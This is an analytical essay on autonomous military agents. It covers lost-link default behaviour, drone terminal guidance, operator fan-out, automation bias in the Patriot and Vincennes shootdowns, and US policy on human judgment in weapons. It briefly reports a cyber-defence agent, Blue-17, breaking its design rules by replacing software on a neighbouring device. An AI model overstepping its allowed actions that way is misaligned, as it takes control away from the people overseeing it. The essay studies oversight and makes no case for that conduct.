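A link can also do damage by coming back. An MQ-9 was landing at Kanoya Air Base in Japan on 22 August 2023 when its crew lost the ability to send it commands. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* reconstructs the next half-minute:

| Seconds after touchdown | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The pilot moved the throttle to idle, as the procedure required |
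| 3 | The uplink failed, and the aircraft automatically applied full power to take off again |
| 12 | The aircraft left the runway |
| 18 | The uplink returned, control passed back to the pilot, and the engine dropped to idle because the throttle lever was still there |
| 22 | The aircraft stalled |
| 29 | The pilot applied full throttle but also raised the nose steeply, which made the stall worse |
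| 33 | The aircraft hit the runway |

The accident destroyed an aircraft worth $21.5 million. The default worked as designed, and the aircraft was climbing until a human regained control. The board named two causes, the loss of the uplink and the crew's failure to either move the throttle to match the automatic setting or switch off the ground transmitter. It also criticised the poor conditions for the data link.

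Blaming the crew does not fix the design problem. The aircraft treated the position of a lever as a command, although the pilot had set it for a landing that was no longer taking place. Designers could require the pilot to accept control with a deliberate action, and keep the engine at the autopilot's current setting when control passes to the pilot. A compulsory waiting period after the link returns would be a cruder solution. It might have saved the aircraft at Kanoya, but over Afghanistan it could have taken away the last minute the controller had to choose where the Reaper crashed.

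Friendly forces can also interrupt contact. According to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* (2021), an MQ-9 lost its uplink while landing in Kuwait in 2020 after another American crew tried to launch an aircraft on the same frequency. The MQ-9 turned left out of control and went off the runway.

### Finishing an attack or choosing a new target

An armed vehicle may lose contact after an operator has chosen its target. If its software only keeps steering towards that target, it is carrying out the operator's decision, but if it searches for something else to attack, it is making a targeting decision that no human has made. US policy makes a similar distinction, including in a clause on lost communications.

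The distinction matters partly because the operator's information goes out of date. Suppose civilians enter the target area at random, once an hour on average. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds, and the chance that civilians arrive in that time is about 0.5 per cent. If a weapon instead searches for half an hour after losing contact, the chance is about 39 per cent. A human decision to attack a particular vehicle now is therefore much better informed than a decision to allow attacks on vehicles in the area later.

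Tracking software can switch by mistake to a target the operator did not choose. In *Preliminary Experimental Results of Context-Aware Teams of Multiple Autonomous Agents*, Martinez-Lorenzo, Hudack and colleagues (2021) tested unarmed drones that followed a person or car. They warn that when two people stand too close together or overlap in the picture, the software may switch from one to the other. An armed drone with the same fault would attack the wrong person, while its records might show one uninterrupted pursuit. What a drone does by default after losing sight of its target therefore matters as much as what it does after losing the link. Breaking off and crashing in an empty place means missing the attack, but it preserves the operator's choice of target, which searching for a similar target does not.

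### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

This distinction became a practical matter with Ukraine's small attack drones. A pilot usually steers a first-person-view (FPV) drone by watching video from its camera. The radio link that carries the video tends to fail near the end of the flight, when accurate steering matters most, because the target may carry a jammer and because trees and hills block the signal as the drone descends.

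Terminal guidance adds a small computer that can follow an object in the video. The pilot finds and marks a target, and the software steers the remaining distance even if the link fails. A human still decides whether to launch, where to search, what to attack and when to hand over the steering. But once the link fails, the pilot cannot call off the attack if a civilian appears or the target turns out to be friendly.

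Reported hit rates are much higher for drones with autonomous guidance, but the figures come from people with different methods and interests. In July 2024 Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that promotes defence technology, told Reuters that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 per cent. He predicted about 80 per cent for drones with AI. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), put the hit rate at 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research organisation, estimated in 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their target.

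By Bondar's figures, a unit needs five to ten unguided drones for each hit, but only one or two guided ones. If the true hit rate is 40 per cent without guidance and 75 per cent with it, the gain is much smaller, but guidance would still be worth buying if it added less than about 88 per cent to the price of a drone. The economic case therefore holds even on sceptical assumptions, but the size of the improvement is much less certain, because none of these figures comes from a controlled comparison with the same pilots, targets and jamming. A hit may also fail to destroy the target, and the figures don't show how often guided drones hit the wrong target.

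Another way to counter jamming is to keep the human in contact. Both sides use drones that trail an optical fibre, which carries video and commands without radio. The pilot can change course or call off the attack at any point before impact. But the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so it replaces terminal guidance only on some missions.

24 Канал reported in August 2026 that the use of guided drones was growing. These drones finish an attack that an operator began, but some Ukrainian systems can do more. The drone maker Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its Scout drone could find and attack 64 types of military object without an operator, and that Ukraine had used it this way on a small scale. After the incidents in the Baltic states, some European officials wondered whether the stray long-range drones had acted autonomously, according to PBS's *NATO's Baltic flank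 in crossfire between Ukrainian drones and Russian targets*. Baltic leaders said Russia had forced the drones off course. The crash site alone will not show whether a drone followed a fixed route on false position data or selected its own destination, because both kinds of drone can end up in the same field.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The same difficulty applies to the best-known claim that a weapon chose human targets by itself. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya described fighting in 2020 in which forces of the internationally recognised government pursued retreating troops loyal to Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft and "lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had hunted down and attacked the troops and their supply convoys. It said operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data connection, which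 it called "fire, forget and find".

The Kargu-2 is a small rotor drone that carries an explosive charge. Its manufacturer, STM, had advertised both manual and autonomous modes. After the panel's findings attracted attention, STM's chief executive told Nikkei Asia that the drone could not select a target and attack unless an operator pressed a button.

The passage supports the claims that the Kargu-2 was used in Libya and that the panel believed it could attack without a link. It doesn't identify a specific attack the drone made in autonomous mode, or anyone it killed in that mode. The panel also listed the Kargu-2 alongside remotely controlled aircraft and other munitions, so the casualties it described may have had other causes. Zachary Kallenborn, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2021, thought an autonomous attack quite possible. STM's denial is weak evidence against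 one, since the company had a commercial interest in the answer and had promoted the autonomous mode. An autonomous attack in 2020 is plausible but unproven. Records from the drone or testimony from its operators could settle the matter, but nobody has published either.

### Uncrewed vessels and combat aircraft in 2026

In newer vehicles, the onboard agent handles whole phases of a mission. In August 2026, the shipbuilder HII announced that the Watcher, a small uncrewed boat developed for the US Marine Corps, had met the goals of a prototype contract. The announcement, carried in Seapower's *HII/MetalCraft Marine Autonomous ROMULUS USV with HII Autonomy* (2026), quotes the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit as saying that the boat can autonomously cross hundreds of miles of contested water, wait in an assigned area while watching for threats, and then sprint to intercept a manoeuvring, uncooperative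 vessel.

People assign the area, and the boat travels, waits and chases. The announcement does not specify who decides that a vessel is a threat, or what the boat may do when it reaches one. A lost link matters little while the boat is crossing open water or waiting. If the link drops during a sprint, the boat could reasonably keep following a vessel that an operator had already picked out, which preserves the option of acting later. Otherwise, breaking off would be safer, because a fast boat closing on a fishing vessel could cause a collision or a panicked response even without firing.

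Questions about lost contact will arise more often as the Navy's drone boats go further from home. *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* (Seck, 2026) reported in October that one of the boats was deploying for the first time.

A pilot in another aircraft "calls plays" for the US Air Force's uncrewed jet, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and software handles the detailed flying. Anduril, which builds one of the two prototypes, said after its first flight in October 2025 that the jet followed a mission plan and managed its own controls and throttle while an operator supervised. In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it had put mission software from Collins Aerospace and Shield AI on the prototypes. A common interface separates this software from each aircraft's flight controls.

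Separating the flight software from the mission software could help when contact fails, because the flight software could still bring the jet home if the mission software was receiving no orders or had been compromised. Air Force leaders have said that a person will authorise any use of weapons. Under that policy, a jet that loses contact with its pilot halfway through a play would need a default that lets it manoeuvre to defend itself, leave the area or finish gathering information, but not begin an attack.

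A pilot who directs several aircraft also depends on the links between them. In an experiment by Martinez-Lorenzo and colleagues, ten drones worked in three groups with limited communications. One drone in the second group was supposed to call up the third group when a person got out of a car, but only one of the third group's three drones took off. The researchers list lost messages, poor light and navigation errors as possible reasons for failures in the test. The two drones that stayed on the ground did no harm, but a drone that missed an order to stop and carried on with its previous task by default would be much more dangerous.

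## What a human supervisor can and cannot do

A working link lets an agent ask a human, but the human's answer is better than the agent's own decision only if the human can supervise effectively. Supervisors need time to judge before the outcome is fixed, information that the agent lacks or has misread, enough understanding of the agent to recognise its mistakes, and the power to change what happens. A supervisor who lacks any one of these may achieve nothing. The scripted supervisor in Rice and colleagues' experiment had perfect information, but many of its orders had no effect because the agents were busy.

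If each of the four conditions holds independently in nine decisions out of ten, all four hold in only about 66 per cent. In the earlier worked example on time-outs, the operator's decision was worth 4 more than the agent's. If an operator who isn't supervising properly approves whatever the agent proposes, asking the operator adds 2.6 on average instead of 4, and the best time-out falls from 6.8 seconds to 2.8. Even over a perfect link, waiting is worthwhile only if the operator supervises properly in more than 37.5 per cent of cases.

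### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Time is usually the first thing to run short when one person looks after several vehicles. Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate the fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related it to how long a robot stays active and how long each interaction takes. In the version that Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, took as their starting point, *A* is the time a vehicle can run alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and *I* is the time a person needs to put it right:

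*N* = *A*/*I* + 1.

If a vehicle can run alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one person can supervise 60/15 + 1 = 5 vehicles. While the operator attends to one vehicle, the other four run alone, and the operator returns to the first just as it needs help again. This schedule leaves no time to rest or look at the wider situation, and no slack if the operator misses something.

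Cummings and Mitchell added the time *W* that a vehicle waits before the operator attends to it:

*N* = *A*/(*I* + *W*) + 1.

If each intervention involves 15 seconds of waiting, the number falls to 60/30 + 1 = 3. The formula counts a vehicle's waiting time as operator time. This is reasonable when the operator has failed to notice a problem, because those seconds are lost. But if the vehicle is waiting because the operator is busy with another one, the same seconds are counted twice and the result is too low.

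Two other calculations suggest that five vehicles are too many. Cummings and Mitchell cite research in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the example, each vehicle takes up 20 per cent of the operator's time, so three vehicles stay below that limit and four exceed it. The second calculation assumes that vehicles request help at random rather than in turn, and that interventions vary in length (both following exponential distributions with the same averages as before). A vehicle then waits about 19 seconds on average for attention when the operator supervises five vehicles, and about 7 seconds when the operator supervises three. An agent that times out after a few seconds would find it hard to distinguish an overloaded operator from a jammed link.

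Cummings and Mitchell tested their extension with 12 people, most of them officers or trainee officers, who each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Different groups used software with different levels of automation. At the highest level, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Waiting caused by the operator not noticing a problem averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waiting caused by the operator being busy with another aircraft. Including the waiting time cut the predicted number of aircraft one person could supervise by 36 per cent with the most automated software and by up to 67 per cent with the less automated versions.

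One version of the software recommended ways to smooth out busy periods in the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they missed other problems. Each group had only three people, so the comparison between versions is weak. But missed problems matter in any system that acts unless someone objects, because failing to notice a proposed attack has the same effect as approving it.

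The formula also applies to cyber-defence agents. At Erbacher's rate of 12 alerts an hour, an analyst spends five minutes on each. If the agent on each vehicle can go an hour without an analyst, one analyst can cover 60/5 + 1 = 13 vehicles, or 7 if each alert also waits five minutes. But if malware strikes all 13 vehicles at once, the last alert waits an hour. Planners should therefore employ enough analysts for the worst hour of an attack as well as the average one.

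In swarm trials, one person has supervised many more vehicles. DARPA's OFFSET programme aimed to let small infantry units use swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots. At its final field exercise in 2021, Julie Adams and colleagues at Oregon State University monitored a commander's workload and found that one person could supervise more than 100 vehicles, although the commander was sometimes overloaded for a few minutes.

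If each vehicle needed 15 seconds of attention, then by the formula one person could supervise 100 vehicles only if each could run alone for about 25 minutes. This limit is misleading for OFFSET because the formula assumes that vehicles are independent and need separate attention. The OFFSET commander gave orders to groups and left the software to assign vehicles to tasks. Ordering ten drones to watch a building might take no longer than ordering one. But approving ten attacks on ten different targets still takes ten judgements, so the OFFSET result is little guide to how many armed vehicles one person could supervise.

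### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Its radar and computers track approaching objects, classify them, and either recommend firing or fire automatically. On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission after the system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

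The Tornado crew's deaths led to a British board of inquiry. The Patriot crew's screen had shown a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft should answer automatically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They also had a limited picture of the airspace, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they depended on a radio relay through another battery.

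The board criticised the computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles as too broad for the threat from Iraq, because they covered missile types found all over the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it descended towards its base. The board also found that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats in general and had not prepared them to identify false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

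The crew could withhold fire but had little else that a supervisor needs. Asking them for a second confirmation would have added little, because they would have been looking at the same symbol. A link to the wider air picture or narrower criteria in the software might have saved the Tornado. Waiting might also have saved it, but could have killed the crew if the missile had been real.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes both shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures, started by an error in an automated decision aid and worsened by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 2005 a Defense Science Board task force likewise found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in this war there were more than 4,000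 allied flights for every missile the Patriots engaged, so even a rare misclassification was likely to involve a friendly aircraft. The task force wanted operators to have more involvement and control, supported by new displays, software and training.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew would have done better to rely more on their computers. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

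The US Navy's investigators found that the system had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, although this data did not clearly identify it as an airliner. Crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and had transmitted a military code. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. The investigators thought stress had probably led the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected.

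Crew error mattered more than automation here, but the displays made the error easier to make. They did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to work this out by comparing successive altitude readings during a battle. The ship's computers had the information the captain needed, but he did not get it in a form he could use.

Checking the machine's classification against separate evidence would have helped both the *Vincennes* and the Patriot crew. A general rule to trust or doubt the machine would have helped only one of them, because the *Vincennes* crew needed to trust it more and the Patriot crew needed to trust it less. The *Vincennes* crew could have reread the altitude, which takes seconds. The Patriot crew, in Kuwait, would have had to consult a wider air picture that the battery could not see directly.

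### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. People may follow its bad advice, or fail to act because it has not warned them. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn ran a survey experiment on how people respond to advice. The participants were 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers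 described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, and varied at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers concluded that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

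These figures measure how often people changed their minds, and some of those changes corrected a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct out of five practice rounds, barely better than guessing. People who know they are nearly guessing may reasonably follow advice from a supposedly well-tested system. An experienced radar operator is in a different position, so the survey is better evidence about how background affects trust than about how often military staff would make errors.

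Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were under 26 and had been to university. The comparison below covers the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough to check it:

| | West Point cadets | Matched public sample |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
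| Rounds in which participants switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted rate of switching when the AI advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds the researchers counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow bad advice. They were also influenced more by how well tested the adviser was said to be than by whether it was human. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, but the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy in the experiment. In service, relying on such a description would protect the cadets only if it were accurate and the tests resembled combat.

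The figure for rejecting correct advice is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they looked at cases where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. However, the cadets' results cover 516 rounds, almost exactly the number expected if every easy round with AI advice were included. In that case, many of the supposed rejections came from cadets who kept a correct answer that the algorithm had just confirmed. The comparison of how often people followed wrong advice doesn't have this problem.

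The cadets were future officers taking a classroom survey, and 55 per cent of those invited did not complete it. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the cadets' greater familiarity with AI rather than their military training. The experiment also didn't measure failures to act when a system gives no warning, which accounted for much of the waiting time that Cummings and Mitchell observed.

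Participants in the experiment also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. A weapon operator often sees the machine's classification first, as the Patriot crew did, and has no independent judgement. The advice was wrong about half the time, whereas a system in service might go weeks without an error. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving an agent can therefore make its supervisor less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

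### AI targeting and the September 2026 hearing

The US war against Iran in 2026 brought these concerns to Congress. They were mainly about decision-support systems, which find and recommend targets for people at headquarters. An operator who approves an attack proposed by an agent on an aircraft faces much the same difficulty. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the notice for a hearing in Washington on 16 September, warned of "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress that day that human approval may not ensure control, because AI is taking a greater role in identifying targets and leaves people less time to intervene.

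The commission's five listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the armed forces, but military leaders had stated their position earlier in the year. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when, and that AI could shorten processes from hours or days to seconds (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" (NBC Palm Springs, *Pentagon Struggles with AI Limits as Iran War Intensifies*, 2026).

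Both sides could be right, because officials were describing who gives the final approval and the witnesses were questioning how meaningful that approval is. Retired general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it, and AI that controls it. Whether AI supports or controls the kill chain depends on what the person does with its recommendation. If operators approve every target the software proposes because they have no time to check, the software is in effect choosing the targets.

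AI can greatly reduce the time and staff needed for targeting. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told the House Armed Services Committee that the department had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe an earlier demonstration in which a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI targeting software, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003.

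Commanders can use the time that targeting software saves to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets. Suppose 20 people have to review 1,000 proposed targets a day. Each reviews 50, which allows about 14 minutes per target in a 12-hour shift with no breaks. If the software proposes twice as many targets and the staff stays the same, each target gets about seven minutes. That may be enough to confirm a tank in an open field, but not to find out whether a building marked as a barracks on an old map is still one. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the speed and scale of AI-assisted targeting can make it impossible to take precautions to protect civilians.

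### Tighter limits or better supervision

One response to weak supervision is to rely on it less. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, says that a human in the loop is "not always a meaningful mitigation", because people checking an AI system's work are unlikely to catch every mistake. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) also warns that people nominally in control may still trust the system too much. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers human-on-the-loop oversight especially likely to fail in real operations.

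A nominal human check can be worse than no check if it leads designers or commanders to give the agent more freedom. Suppose an automatic defence that may fire only at fast objects in a closed area is wrong in one engagement in 1,000. Because a human now approves each shot, commanders let the system operate in busier airspace, where five of every 1,000 proposed engagements are wrong. The human must then catch at least 80 per cent of the errors to match the safety of the more limited system. The West Point cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in practice rounds with no time limit, so even cadets who ignored the machine would fall short if they did no better in service.

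This argument supports narrow limits, but it doesn't justify removing people from a system that operates in busy airspace. The Patriot was also highly automated, and its classification rules were too broad. The argument also depends on defining the limits in advance, which is feasible for a ship's last-ditch defence against missiles or for a cyber-defence agent that quarantines known malware. It is much harder for attacks on people or vehicles in a town, where a machine cannot recognise every civilian by speed or location.

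The other response is to improve supervision. The cadets' results suggest that training can reduce automation bias, though they don't prove that training caused the difference. Operators could practise with false alarms, which the Patriot crew's training had neglected, and record their own judgement before seeing the machine's classification. Designers could display evidence that conflicts with that classification. On the *Vincennes*, an upward arrow beside the aircraft's symbol might have been enough. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* identifies the interaction between people and machines as the main danger, which is a reason to test them together.

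Slowing down helps only when people can choose the pace. Commanders planning attacks on buildings can usually allow another hour for review, though a mobile target may leave in the meantime. A crew facing an incoming missile cannot wait, and neither can an analyst responding to malware that spreads in seconds. For those decisions, people have to do most of their supervising beforehand, when they set the agent's limits, and afterwards, when they examine what it did. Someone should still be able to shut the agent down, but nobody should count on that person to catch every mistake.

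For slower decisions, a military can test whether human supervision helps. It could insert known errors among the proposals in an exercise, at a realistic pace and with a realistic number of vehicles, and record how many the operators reject. If they must catch 80 per cent, catching 90 out of 100 would be convincing evidence, but 45 out of 50 would not, because the true rate could still be as low as 78 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The test should also count how many correct proposals the operators reject, since someone who rejects everything would catch every error. If operators fail at the planned pace, commanders can give each of them fewer vehicles or targets and test again.

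## What the rules require when no human can be reached

Commanders who set an agent's limits before departure must follow their own forces' policies and the law of war. Most of these rules concern weapons, and few mention lost contact. A US directive included a clause on lost contact from 2012 until 2023, when the Department of Defense removed it. Cyber-defence agents come under separate, much looser rules.

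### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It is an internal order, so the department can change it without asking Congress.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. This includes weapons that an operator watches and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find possible targets, track them, rank them, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack. Ukraine's drones with terminal guidance would count as semi-autonomous.

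A specific target group is a particular set of objects, such as one formation of tanks, not a model of tank. An operator who orders a drone to destroy the four tanks at a crossroads has selected the targets, but an order to destroy any tank of that model in the valley leaves the selection to the drone.

Designers of both kinds of weapon must make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. Most autonomous weapons must also pass a review by two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before entering service. The reviewers verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intends, and that it takes account of risks to people and things other than the target. A substantial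 change to the algorithms, the targets or the operating environment requires a new review.

Some defensive weapons are exempt from the review. They include operator-supervised weapons that protect bases and crewed platforms from sudden or massed attack, as long as they select only materiel, such as incoming missiles, and not people. The 2023 version extended the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations.

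It is unclear how this extension applies when the link fails. An operator-supervised weapon is designed to let operators stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon has failed. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. On a strict reading, if a gun on an uncrewed boat keeps choosing targets after jamming has cut off its operator, the gun is not operator-supervised and needs the senior review. On a looser reading, the gun is operator-supervised as long as the operator could intervene over a working link. A cautious designer would make the gun stop choosing targets when the link fails, but an enemy could then disarm the boat by jamming the link.

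### The clause on lost communications

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of the directive, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if the communications link became poor or failed, the weapon "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" unless an authorised operator had already selected them. The department kept this clause when it amended the directive in 2017, updating only titles and references.

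The 2023 version drops the clause and mentions degraded communications only in its definition of failure. The practical change is smaller than it seems. The 2012 clause was a condition for ordinary approval, and a weapon that did not meet it could still go ahead if senior officials agreed. Under the 2023 version, a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no autonomous mode. A drone designed to search for new targets after losing its link has such a mode, so it still needs senior approval.

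The two versions differ more in how they treat mistakes. Under the 2012 clause, the design had to prevent the weapon from selecting new targets, whatever the cause. The 2023 definition depends on what the weapon is intended to do, and a jump by its tracking software from one vehicle to another is not intended. The directive treats such an error as a failure and, instead of prohibiting it outright, requires developers to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The old clause was also easier to test, since testers could cut the link and see whether the weapon chose a new target.

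The 2023 version is stricter in another respect. Both versions require a weapon to complete an engagement within a time that fits the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must terminate the engagement or get further input from an operator. The 2023 version adds limits on the geographic area and other conditions. A weapon that reaches one of these limits without a link cannot get further input, so it must terminate the engagement. But if the commander sets a wide area and a long time, losing the link does not by itself require the weapon to stop.

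The 2023 directive was still in force in the summer of 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the directive's review process as the existing one, which senators wanted to write into law.

### Whether judgment before launch is enough

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic have long objected that "appropriate levels of human judgment" is too vague to restrain anyone and that officials can waive the rules. The Arms Control Association also notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

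In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version allows a waiver of the basic requirement for human judgment. After a waiver, a weapon could still enter service without the senior officials having verified that it met that requirement. The 2012 version also barred waivers of the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that bar, although a separate section still requires legal reviews for all these weapons.

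Defenders of the standard consider its flexibility an advantage. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government argued that human judgment concerns how, when, where and why people use a weapon, and does not require manual control throughout an attack. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and many homing missiles find their target after launch. The directive classes such missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely only the selected targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. Türkiye took a similar position at the UN in 2026, when its delegate said, according to a UN transcript, that references to human judgment and control should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use.

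The comparison with shells is persuasive only for short attacks. A shell lands within a minute or two, whereas a drone may search for hours. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that civilians enter the target area at random once an hour on average. If a commander will accept at most a 5 per cent chance that civilians have arrived since the last human check, permission to attack must lapse after about three minutes. In an empty stretch of sea, where a fishing boat might pass once a week, permission could last more than eight hours. Judgment before launch is therefore a reasonable control for as long as the facts it was based on are likely to remain true. The directive would restrain commanders more if it required them to estimate how long that will be and set the weapon to stop by then.

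### Rules for cyber-defence agents

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unarmed platforms or to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". It therefore covers neither the surveillance aircraft with the suspicious configuration change nor the agent that defends its computers.

The Pentagon's general AI principles, adopted in 2020, still apply to a cyber-defence agent that uses AI. The "governable" principle requires the Pentagon to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but it does not require anyone to approve the system's actions beforehand. An agent that quarantines a file and reports it an hour later could comply, as long as someone can switch the agent off. The principle does not specify how to switch off an agent that has no communications link.

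The 2018 edition of *Cyberspace Operations*, a US joint doctrine publication, separates cyber-defence measures inside the network that a force is defending from responses outside it, on systems whose owners have not given permission. Responses outside the network need a properly coordinated military order. Measures inside it also need authority, but commanders can give that in advance. An isolated agent may therefore remove malware from its own vehicle under standing permission, but it may not attack the enemy computer that the malware came from.

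Blue-17 broke the NATO design's rules when it replaced the software on a neighbouring device, but it stayed inside a friendly network. Under US doctrine, this would probably count as an internal measure, so its unit's standing orders would determine whether it needed approval. Standing orders therefore matter more for cyber-defence agents than any published policy. They should specify which actions the agent may take alone, on which devices, and for how long.

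A cyber-defence agent on an armed drone comes partly under Directive 3000.09 because the directive covers the security of the whole weapon. Developers must test the weapon's resistance to cyber-attack and test that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. The officials who wrote this rule presumably had upgrades in mind, but an agent that disables part of the targeting software in flight also changes the weapon. Developers could test in advance every state in which the agent might leave the weapon, but if the agent can switch off any of ten components independently, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such states. It would be simpler to have the agent lock the weapon whenever it changes anything that affects targeting.

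### Congress and the new command

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons and military AI to its draft of the annual defence policy bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require systems to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an engagement
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
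- give controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The first four depend on contact with the weapon. If the law required them to work at every moment, an uncrewed weapon could not attack while its link was jammed. If the law only required designers to build them in, it would change little for a drone already out of contact. Congress would need to choose between these meanings, or specify what the weapon must do when supervision becomes impossible. Records are useful even after a flight without contact, but an attack drone that explodes on its target destroys any records it has not already transmitted.

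The draft would also write the senior review into law, so that a defense secretary could not abolish it with a new directive. It would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help prevent more accidents like those in the Navy's drone-boat trials. It would prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Even with these limits, the committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft would require the Pentagon's test office to check that the weapons work as expected, though the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

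Only the committee had approved the draft when the association reported on it in its July/August issue. The provisions will not bind anyone until both houses of Congress agree on a final bill and the president signs it.

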